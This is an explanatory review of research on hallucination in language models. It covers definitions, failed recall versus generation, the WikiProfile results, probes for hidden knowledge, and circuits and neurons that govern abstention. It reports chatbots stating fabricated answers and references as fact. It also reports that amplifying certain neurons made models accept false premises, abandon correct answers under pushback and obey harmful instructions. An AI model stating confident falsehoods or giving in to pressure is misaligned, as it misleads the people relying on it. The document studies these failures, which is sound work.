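# Hallucination in language models: failed retrieval, a product of how text is generated, and what disclaimers do about responsibility

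## What is a hallucination, and what is the disagreement about?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. Their text sometimes includes false statements that are as fluent as the true ones. Researchers call a false statement a hallucination when the model presents it as fact without signalling doubt. A wrong answer that opens with "I'm not sure, but" is therefore not a hallucination, and neither is "I don't know", which researchers call an abstention.

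*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. On 11 November 2025, the researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were made up. The initials fit a real organisation, the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT said that PGGB can stand for different things, but presented its made-up answer as one of the most common meanings.

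Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have dropped substantially since the early models, but the problem persists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems. According to the report, existing techniques lower the failure rate, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

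### How a model produces an answer

A model builds its answer one piece at a time. Software first cuts the question into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, how likely that token is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. Written out, the probability of a whole sequence is a product of such steps:

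$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Usually several continuations are plausible. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The model chooses among them partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

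Suppose that DeepSeek's expansion began with the token "Perfect". From that point on "Perfect" was part of the text to continue, and a word starting with G became a likely next step. Three more steps like that yield a phrase with the right initials that refers to nothing. Every probability along the way measures how well a token fits the text before it, and no step in the basic procedure compares the finished phrase with a list of organisations. "I don't know" is just another string of tokens, and it appears only when those tokens are probable enough. (Claude's expansion does not even match the initials. One possible reason is that models process tokens and not letters, which Kalai and colleagues give as the reason why models miscount the letters in a word.)

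The probabilities come from the model's weights. A language model is a neural network, a set of simple processing units in layers, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between units. According to OpenAI, the weights contain no copies of the training text. There is no entry for PGGB that a programmer could open and read. Facts still affect the weights, and storing a fact this way is called encoding. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates that each weight can hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would hold 250 to 500 gigabytes. However, *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge takes up so much of this space that the capacity for isolated, random facts is orders of magnitude below the number of weights.

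Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over a very large body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. The predictions start out close to random and improve over millions of sentences. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody labels these sentences "true" or "false". The algorithm therefore adjusts the weights in the same way whether a sentence is true or false.

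Pretraining produces a program that continues text. Later training, usually called post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers questions. In one common technique, people rate answers, and developers then adjust the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Developers also use this stage to reduce errors and encourage the model to abstain from answering when it is unsure.

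Document retrieval happens after training, when a user asks something, and it doesn't change the weights. Software searches the web or a database and adds the text it finds to the model's input, and the model then generates token by token as before. With a page from the Production Guild in the input, "Production" would become a very likely first word, but not a certain one.

"Retrieval" can mean looking up outside documents, but some researchers also use it for getting a stored fact out of the model's own weights. "Recall" is a better word for the second meaning. A model that answered "Production Guild of Great Britain" without any outside text would be recalling the name. A model that copied the name from a web page would be relying on document retrieval, and its weights might contain no trace of the guild.

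### False about the world, or unfaithful to a document

In an invented example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a model summarises a news article about a company called TechCorp, whose quarterly revenue of 2.1 billion dollars fell short of the 2.3 billion that analysts expected. The model writes that TechCorp exceeded expectations. A reader can catch this error from the article alone. In another example, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, with no document supplied, and names Haruki Murakami. The prize went to Jon Fosse, but a reader needs a source from outside the conversation to catch the error. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) call the first kind of error a faithfulness hallucination and the second a factuality hallucination. The three expansions of PGGB are factuality hallucinations.

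A statement can be true of the world and still contradict the source the model was given. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user supplies a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. People disagree about whether this counts as a hallucination because the word's meaning has changed over time. Researchers in machine translation first applied "hallucination" to translations that had nothing to do with the source text. People working on summarisation then used it for any claim the source did not support, even a correct one. The word came to cover false statements in general only as models began answering questions without a source.

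Some researchers want to reverse that last step. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), whose *HalluLens* tests were developed largely at Meta, reserve "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and, after the Paris Games, a user asks it where the latest Summer Olympics took place. If it answers Tokyo, they count this as a factual error and not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. If it confidently describes a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, they count that as a hallucination. They separate the two because they need different remedies. Teaching the model to abstain would stop it from describing the bookstore but would not teach it about Paris, which an up-to-date document would supply.

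That is a good reason to record the two errors separately. It is a weaker reason not to call the Tokyo answer a hallucination, because that answer misleads readers just as the bookstore answer does. Under the broader definition, a hallucination is a false statement presented as fact without signalling doubt, so both answers qualify. The TechCorp summary also qualifies, because it misstates what the article reports.

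### Why some researchers reject the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that the word is wrong for language models because they have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for incorrect details that a patient produces without realising they are incorrect and without meaning to deceive. The US standards agency, NIST, also uses "confabulation" in its list of generative AI risks in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The framework records a complaint from commenters that both "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines.

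Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, wanted a harsher word than "hallucination". Emsley, who edits the journal *Schizophrenia*, asked the chatbot for literature on the thalamus and received five references. The first led to a real study on a different subject, and three of the other four could not be found. Emsley called these "fabrications and falsifications", terms for research misconduct, and accepted "confabulations" only on the assumption that no malice was involved.

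"Confabulation" has not settled the matter, because researchers define it differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* restricts it to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In its example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, under identical instructions, sometimes answers correctly and sometimes gets one letter wrong. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, restrict the word to confident errors that no rewording or change of settings corrects. By their definition, the sotorasib error is not a confabulation, because the model sometimes answers correctly. "Hallucination" is no more precise, but it is the word most people recognise.

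### The retrieval view and the generation view

On the retrieval view, a hallucination is mainly a failure to get at the right fact. That would explain why the three chatbots did not answer "Production Guild of Great Britain". The fact may be missing from the model's weights, present but out of reach, or in a document that nobody fetched. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) sets out the part of this view that concerns the model's own memory. An empty shelf is a fact the model never encoded, and a lost key is one it encoded but cannot recall when asked. Both produce the same wrong answer, so a test that only marks answers right or wrong cannot distinguish them.

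If a model never stored a fact ("empty shelves"), Calderon and colleagues suggest a larger model or broader training data. If it stored the fact but can't recall it ("lost keys"), they suggest later training that makes better use of what the model has stored, or letting the model generate intermediate reasoning before it answers. In their experiments, recall appeared to be the main bottleneck in the strongest models they tested. Document retrieval is a similar remedy, since it supplies the fact from outside the model. On this view, progress means replacing hallucinations with right answers.

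Proponents of the generation view hold that hallucinations arise from how models learn and produce plausible text, even when the training data is correct. A missing fact explains why the chatbots didn't give the right answer, but it doesn't by itself explain why they gave a wrong one when they could have said "I don't know". NIST calls confabulations "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", since the models approximate the statistics of their training data.

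Kalai and colleagues make the argument in more detail. A model that has seen enough text rarely misspells, because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If someone's birthday is absent from the training data, the model can't infer it from the rest of the data, yet it has learned in pretraining that a date belongs in that place in the sentence. They prove, under stated assumptions, that such factual errors occur even when the training data contains none. Later training should remove these errors, but they argue that it does so only partly, because most of the tests developers use to compare models score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help the score. They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating in the question itself how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are scored, which they call an open rubric.

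On the generation view, supplying more facts cannot remove every hallucination, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. This does not imply that models will always hallucinate. OpenAI rejects that conclusion because a model can abstain when uncertain.

Many researchers accept parts of both views. Kalai and colleagues list document retrieval among the effective mitigations. Bang and colleagues trace hallucinations both to gaps in the training data and to faults in how models learn. Kim and colleagues build the division into their categories, separating errors that can be corrected by rewording the question from errors that no rewording corrects. The disagreement is about what share of hallucinations each view explains and where the next improvement will come from. If a model could recall every fact in its weights and find every relevant document, someone who holds the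 retrieval view would expect few hallucinations to remain. On the generation view, one would still expect hallucinations wherever the answer was in neither the weights nor the documents, unless training had also made the model more likely to abstain than to guess.

### What a disclaimer adds

Companies also respond to hallucination by warning readers, which leaves the model unchanged. Many chatbots carry a general warning, a fixed notice such as "AI can make mistakes" that is the same for every answer. NIST likewise locates the risk in how people respond to false content. They believe it, often because of its confident tone, and then act on it or pass it on. A general warning would look the same beneath the wrong expansion "Perfect Guard Group Buy" as beneath a correct one. A targeted warning marks particular answers, claims or subjects as likely to be wrong.

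A general warning that errors occur does not settle who has to prevent or catch them. It could be the provider (the company that built the model), the deployer (the organisation that put it in front of users), or the user. The answer depends partly on the disputed question of what causes the errors. If the missing fact was in a document that the deployer could have connected to the chatbot, the deployer was well placed to prevent the error. If the error came from pretraining and from tests that reward guessing, the provider has far more power to change those than the deployer or the user. The user can check the answer, but someone who asks what PGGB stands for usually does not already know.

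Had any of the three models encoded the guild's name, and would rephrasing the question have elicited it? Why does a model guess when it could abstain? Would a web search have prevented the error or only made it less likely? How much of the problem would remain if the training data were perfect? To judge whether a new model is better, a developer has to decide whether to count an abstention as a failure. If someone acts on an invented answer and suffers a loss, it matters what the on-screen notice said, whether such notices change how people behave, and whether a court will let the company rely on the notice.

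## Are false answers failures to recall facts the model has stored?

A February 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues is the strongest evidence that many wrong answers come from failed recall rather than missing facts. One example from the study is the question of which band made its debut at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). If a chatbot names another band, the model may never have encoded the fact, or it may be unable to recall it when the question starts from the club. If the problem is recall, the model might still answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played.

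### Telling a missing fact from an inaccessible one

Calderon and colleagues tested models' behaviour rather than inspecting their weights, because companies keep the weights of their strongest models private and researchers disagree about how reliably anyone can read facts from weights. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one where it probably appeared during training. They used facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they assemble training data. An automated pipeline built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted facts from the openings of articles, wrote questions about them, and used web search to discard questions with more than one right answer.

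The resulting test, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Its ten questions are:

- Two encoding questions. One gives the model the Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" and lets it continue. The other gives the same text and then asks for the bassist's name.
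- Four knowledge questions, without the article. Two are direct and ask for the bassist. Two are reverse and ask for the band. Each comes in a wording close to Wikipedia's and in a casual one.
- Multiple-choice versions of the four knowledge questions.

The researchers put each question to 13 models eight times, both with and without "thinking", which is intermediate text that a model generates before it answers. Another model marked the replies. The grade of a question $q$ is the share of right answers among the replies that were clearly right ($c_q$) or clearly wrong ($i_q$):

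$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$

A model encodes a fact if at least one of the two encoding questions gets a grade above 0.5 without thinking. It knows the fact only if all four knowledge questions get a grade above 0.5. Combining the two tests gives five "knowledge profiles". In direct recall, the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking. In recall with thinking, it encodes the fact but knows it only when it thinks first. In a recall failure, it encodes the fact but does not know it either way. In an encoding failure, it neither encodes nor knows the fact. In inference without encoding, it fails the encoding questions but gets the fact right with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts.

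| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 0.5% |

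GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Yet without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 about a third. With thinking, both still failed to recall 11 to 12%. GPT-5 had encoded three in four of the facts it could not recall either with or without thinking.

Making a model bigger mostly helps it store more facts. The largest model in Google's openly available Gemma 3 family has 27 times as many weights as the smallest. Encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. Recall failures rose from 13% to 32% because the larger model had stored many more facts that it could fail to recall.

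Calderon and colleagues picked facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could test even small models. The 95 to 98% figure therefore doesn't estimate what share of the facts people might ask about is stored in these models. The researchers also acknowledge that their results may not carry over to sources other than Wikipedia. A fact that appears once in the training data, such as a private person's birthday, is much more likely not to be stored at all.

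The definitions also widen the gap between encoding and knowing, because a model must pass only one question to count as encoding a fact but four to count as knowing it. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two encoding questions 99% of the time but all four knowledge questions only 66% of the time. It would seem to have a serious recall problem even though it did equally well on every question. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller in practice. Even under a more lenient definition that counts only the two direct questions, GPT-5 fails on 17% of the facts it encoded. Some recall failures are therefore real, but their number depends on what a model must do to count as knowing a fact.

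### Reverse questions and rare facts

GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when the question was direct but only 74% when it was reversed. Berglund and colleagues had earlier called this pattern the reversal curse. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer "What is B?" One explanation is that the model learned the link in only one direction, such as from "Oasis" to "Boardwalk" but not from "Boardwalk" to "Oasis".

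The multiple-choice results count against that explanation. Given four options, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Models could often pick out the band when they could not name it. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the link exists in both directions but that recall fails in one. However, picking the right option is weaker evidence of a stored fact than producing the answer unaided, because the options can help in other ways. For example, the reverse question about Love and Money mentions Friends Again as the musicians' former band and then offers "Friends Again" as an option, which a model could rule out without having stored anything about either band.

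Rare facts show a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 85% of the encoded facts in the popular group and 63% in the unpopular one. For the strongest models on this test, limited capacity now accounts for less of the trouble with rare facts than failed recall does, although earlier researchers usually blamed capacity. Even the least-viewed pages are on Wikipedia, so their facts may not be very rare, and page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in the training data.

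### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

Saying where Oasis first played doesn't take a chain of reasoning, so it's not obvious why thinking should help. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one in eight is right by luck. Calderon and colleagues reject this explanation for models trained to think, because those models became more consistent. A model might also infer the answer, for example from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club. But thinking recovered no more than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, against at least 40% of those it had.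 The researchers take this as a sign that thinking mostly brings out stored facts. They acknowledge that it doesn't rule out inference, since a model that lacks one fact about Oasis may lack the related facts too.

Training a model to reason seems to matter. Developers had not trained the Gemma 3 models to do this, and when a prompt asked three of them to reason step by step, they got at least one answer right more often but became less consistent. Models trained to reason may also fall short. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four of them with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that by default they do not reason in the way that best helps them recall what they know. It also reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can improve this.

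In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that thinking helped models answer simple factual questions they otherwise had practically no chance of getting right, partly because the models generated related facts first. But thinking can also introduce errors. When a model invented one of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be false too.

### Earlier evidence of hidden knowledge

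The idea that models store more than they express is older than WikiProfile. The first detailed evidence came from small open models, where researchers can inspect the numbers a model computes to produce each token. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that uses those numbers to predict whether an answer is right.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe of the model's internal activations to choose among them. On trivia questions that a model usually got wrong but occasionally got right, the probe's choice was sometimes 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's usual answer. The activations could therefore point to the right answer while the model kept generating a wrong one. But a probe trained on one task rarely worked well on a task requiring different skills, so the researchers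 had not found a general signal of truth.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Inside-Out*. They took about 1,700 questions on subjects such as spouses and record labels, and drew 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. If none of the answers was right, they added the right one. They then paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often each scoring method ranked the right one higher. If a probe ranks the answers better than any method based on the model's output probabilities, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

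One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model, Gemma 2 9B, gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones made eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them, and the probe did so in all eight.

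Over all the questions, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score from output probabilities, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 to 57% higher for Gemma 2. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

This is good evidence that hidden knowledge exists, but hidden knowledge accounts for a limited share of the errors. The models' ordinary answers were right 21% of the time. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates and used the probe to choose among them, accuracy rose to 32%. The probe's choice was still wrong on about two questions in three, even though the right answer was always among the candidates. A better probe might choose correctly more often, but for models of this size the experiment does not show that failed recall explains most errors. This fits the many encoding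 failures of the smaller Gemma 3 models on WikiProfile. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of what looks like hidden knowledge is ordinary recall that depends on context, and that a suitable prompt could bring it out.

### Errors that rewording can correct

Kim and colleagues tested in October 2026 whether models give false answers because they fail to recall facts they have stored. When a model got a question wrong, they asked again using 30 paraphrases, several different instructions and five settings for how the software picks tokens. If any attempt produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If every attempt was wrong and none expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. If no attempt was right but at least one expressed doubt, they classified the question as expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination.

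The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

The researchers tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and other short factual questions. Of the questions the models first got wrong, the researchers classed 62% as semantic illusions, 36% as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. Most errors therefore appear to concern facts the models could recall with a different prompt.

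But more attempts also mean more chances to guess. Suppose a model has no idea of the answer and a 5% chance of guessing it each time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one right answer is 40% in ten attempts and 79% in thirty. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable, which rules out hints, but the model could still have guessed correctly by luck. In the typical semantic illusion, the model answered only 13 to 17% of the rewordings correctly. They also note that adding paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. WikiProfile is stricter, because a majority of the graded replies must be right. The 62% is therefore better read as the share of errors where the model can give a right answer than as the share where it has reliably stored the fact.

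Calderon and colleagues compared the Wikipedia-like wordings with the casual ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. Their finding is compatible with the previous result if a new wording loses about as many right answers as it gains. Answers to individual questions then change, but the average stays the same. Either luck or unstable recall would produce this pattern.

Kim and colleagues also argue that different remedies work for the two kinds of error. They re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each method only the original question. Methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they tried to correct, but only 2 to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. The difference suggests that the labels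 are useful, although luck could explain part of it, because an easily guessed answer is more likely both to turn up among the rewordings and to appear when a method has the model try again.

Detection methods based on uncertainty gave their highest hallucination scores to questions in the expressed-uncertainty group, where the model had admitted doubt at least once. When the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", these methods missed half of the remaining confabulations, though results varied widely by method. Only methods that use a model's internal numbers detected confabulations better than they detected semantic illusions.

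The researchers then audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident error, while 40% counted any factual error. Among the papers that the team followed through every stage of the audit, about a third of the total, 14 concluded that a model needed new knowledge, but ten of those had not checked whether the error persisted when the prompt was reworded. In a survey of 24 first authors, 23 said that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work. Much of the literature therefore cannot show whether the errors it reports come from missing facts or from failed recall.

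### Why a wrong answer appears at all

Failed recall explains why "Oasis" is missing from an answer, but not why another band's name is there. Calderon and colleagues did not set out to study why a wrong name appears. Their prompts asked only for short answers, and their grading excludes abstentions, which were rare.

Kim and colleagues also added an instruction telling the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The instruction contained no facts about the questions. For most of the errors that no rewording could correct, the models could express doubt but had not done so under the other instructions. The change is smaller than it looks, however, because a single expression of doubt moves a question out of the confabulation group. A user who saw only the answer to the original question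 may still have seen a confident falsehood.

In the Volvo question, "Volvo Buses" ranked first by the model's internal numbers, so the missing answer looks like a failure of recall. That doesn't explain the wrong answer, which probably arose because "B58" often appears near "BMW" in text. Orgad and colleagues, who had found some of the best early evidence for hidden knowledge, also suggest an explanation based on how text is generated. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely tokens, so processes favouring likely text may override those favouring true text.

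Perfect recall would still remove a large share of errors. On WikiProfile, GPT-5 with thinking could not supply roughly 16% of the facts, and perfect recall of the facts it had stored would cut that to 4%. For the remaining 4%, it would have to consult a document or abstain. This share could be much larger on subjects that Wikipedia does not cover, but nobody has measured it in the same way.

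## What decides whether a model answers or says it does not know?

When a model fails to recall a fact, its training partly determines whether it states a false one or says it does not know. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a conversation, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

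In the training text, a sentence that starts like the first prompt usually continues with the name of a sport, so pretraining favours a guess. Later training discourages such guesses when the model is acting as an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues investigated how this works inside the model.

### Declining by default

A single neuron, one of the network's processing units, usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers trained a second network to imitate part of Claude, using units called features that often correspond to one recognisable concept, such as a sport or a type of name. They traced which features strengthened or weakened which others while producing a response, then checked the results by turning features up or down in Claude itself.

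In the conversation about Batkin, features related to sport made the name of a sport more likely, but a group the researchers call the "can't answer" features had more influence and made "I apologize" more likely. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant switch on this group, whatever the question is. Declining therefore seems to be the default, and features for unfamiliar names reinforce it.

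When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". Turning up the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Turning them down in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

This mechanism can also misfire. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team, the model declined. In the Karpathy question, several of the known-person and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed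 the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned down those known-person and known-answer features far enough, the model declined this question too.

Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the model's default of saying it does not know, even though the model had no correct title ready. Once it started to answer, a famous paper from his field was a likely continuation. The result would be the same whether the model had never stored the title of a real Karpathy paper or had stored one and failed to recall it.

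Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they published the successes. They also had to change the features much more strongly than they vary naturally. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not by itself make the model decline the Jordan question, although their account predicts that it would. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

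### How models recognise a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in smaller open models. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active almost only on known or almost only on unknown names. One feature was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers and did so for all four kinds of name.

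The researchers then asked the smaller model's chat version 100 questions about unknown names. It declined some of them without any intervention. Turning up the unknown-name feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100%, and removing that feature's influence from the weights greatly reduced the rate. Turning up the known-name feature made the model decline slightly less often. In one example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but made up an answer when the researchers turned up the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

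Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which had only been pretrained, but the same features also controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. Pretraining therefore seems to produce the ability to recognise names, and later training seems to connect that ability to declining.

The same features also affect recall. Components called attention heads move information between positions in the text, and some of them carry facts about a named person or thing to the point where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names, and turning up the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names. Recall and the decision to answer are different steps, but one signal influences both, so they are not fully independent.

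Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found a comparable signal in Qwen3-4B, a newer model that can think before answering. They compared the model's activity on pairs of questions such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?", where the second novel is invented. Adding the average difference in activity to the middle layers made the model abstain more often on invented names, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often. The results were nearly the same with thinking on or off.

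However, adding the difference also made the model abstain on questions it could have answered. The signal overlaps with the signals for ambiguous questions and harmful requests, and changing one affected the others. A developer who weakened this signal to remove needless "I don't know" answers could therefore make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### When the signal is too weak

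A model may have a signal that it should abstain and still answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Some of their questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text from which the necessary information was missing. Just before the model generated its first token, they compared two scores:

$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x)$

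Here $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer to question $x$, and $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention. If the difference is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.81, where chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1). So the models responded differently to unanswerable questions, but they still leaned towards answering 27% of them, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

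Nguyen and colleagues traced the difference between answering and abstaining to typically about 5% of each model's components. In roughly the first 80% of the layers, the components pushed towards an answer even on questions where the model eventually abstained. Most of the push towards abstaining came in the later layers and was often too weak to overcome the earlier push towards answering.

Simply strengthening the components that favour abstention is a poor remedy. Moderate strengthening cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models leaned towards answering from 30% to 20%, but raised needless abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 42%. The division into components for and against answering is also too simple. When the researchers removed components they had classed as promoting answers, the models became more likely to answer. Their explanation is that these components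 also help to separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

A small classifier that read the individual components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own inclination, and it cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. It also did about 7 percentage points better than the models' inclination on two sets of questions it had not seen in training. The models therefore contained information about when to abstain that was not fully reflected in their output. But the study does not cover answerable questions that a model gets wrong, such as the one about Karpathy. A signal that a passage lacks the answer may also differ from a signal that the model's memory lacks it.

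### Neurons associated with hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that predict false answers. They asked six models each trivia question ten times, and for each model kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong without abstaining. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model generated the key words of the answer. They then trained a classifier that had to ignore almost all neurons, and it needed between 1 and 35 in every 100,000.

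The table shows how often the classifier correctly distinguished false answers from true ones. It was trained on trivia only.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 75.5% | 91.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% | 69.5% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 71.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 66.0% | 43.1% |
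| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 74.3% | 96.7% |

A classifier using the same number of randomly chosen neurons got 56 to 68% right on trivia. On invented things, random neurons reached 81% for Mistral 7B, which makes the 91% from the selected neurons less impressive, and the method failed on Llama 3.1 8B.

To test whether the neurons affect the models' behavior, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more compliant. They more often accepted false premises (such as that cats have feathers), followed misleading passages, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and obeyed harmful instructions. Compliance rose more steeply in the smaller models, and not always steadily. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply with requests, which results in hallucination among other things.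 The experiment is good evidence that the neurons affect compliance, but for ordinary factual errors it shows only that the neurons predict them.

A replication suggests that the effect on factual answers is small. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) selected nine such neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Silencing them lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The lower accuracy does not rule out a drop in false answers, because the researchers counted refusals as wrong. Replacing a false answer with a refusal would leave accuracy unchanged, and replacing a right answer with one would lower it. The researchers also did not check whether silencing the neurons damaged the model's other abilities.

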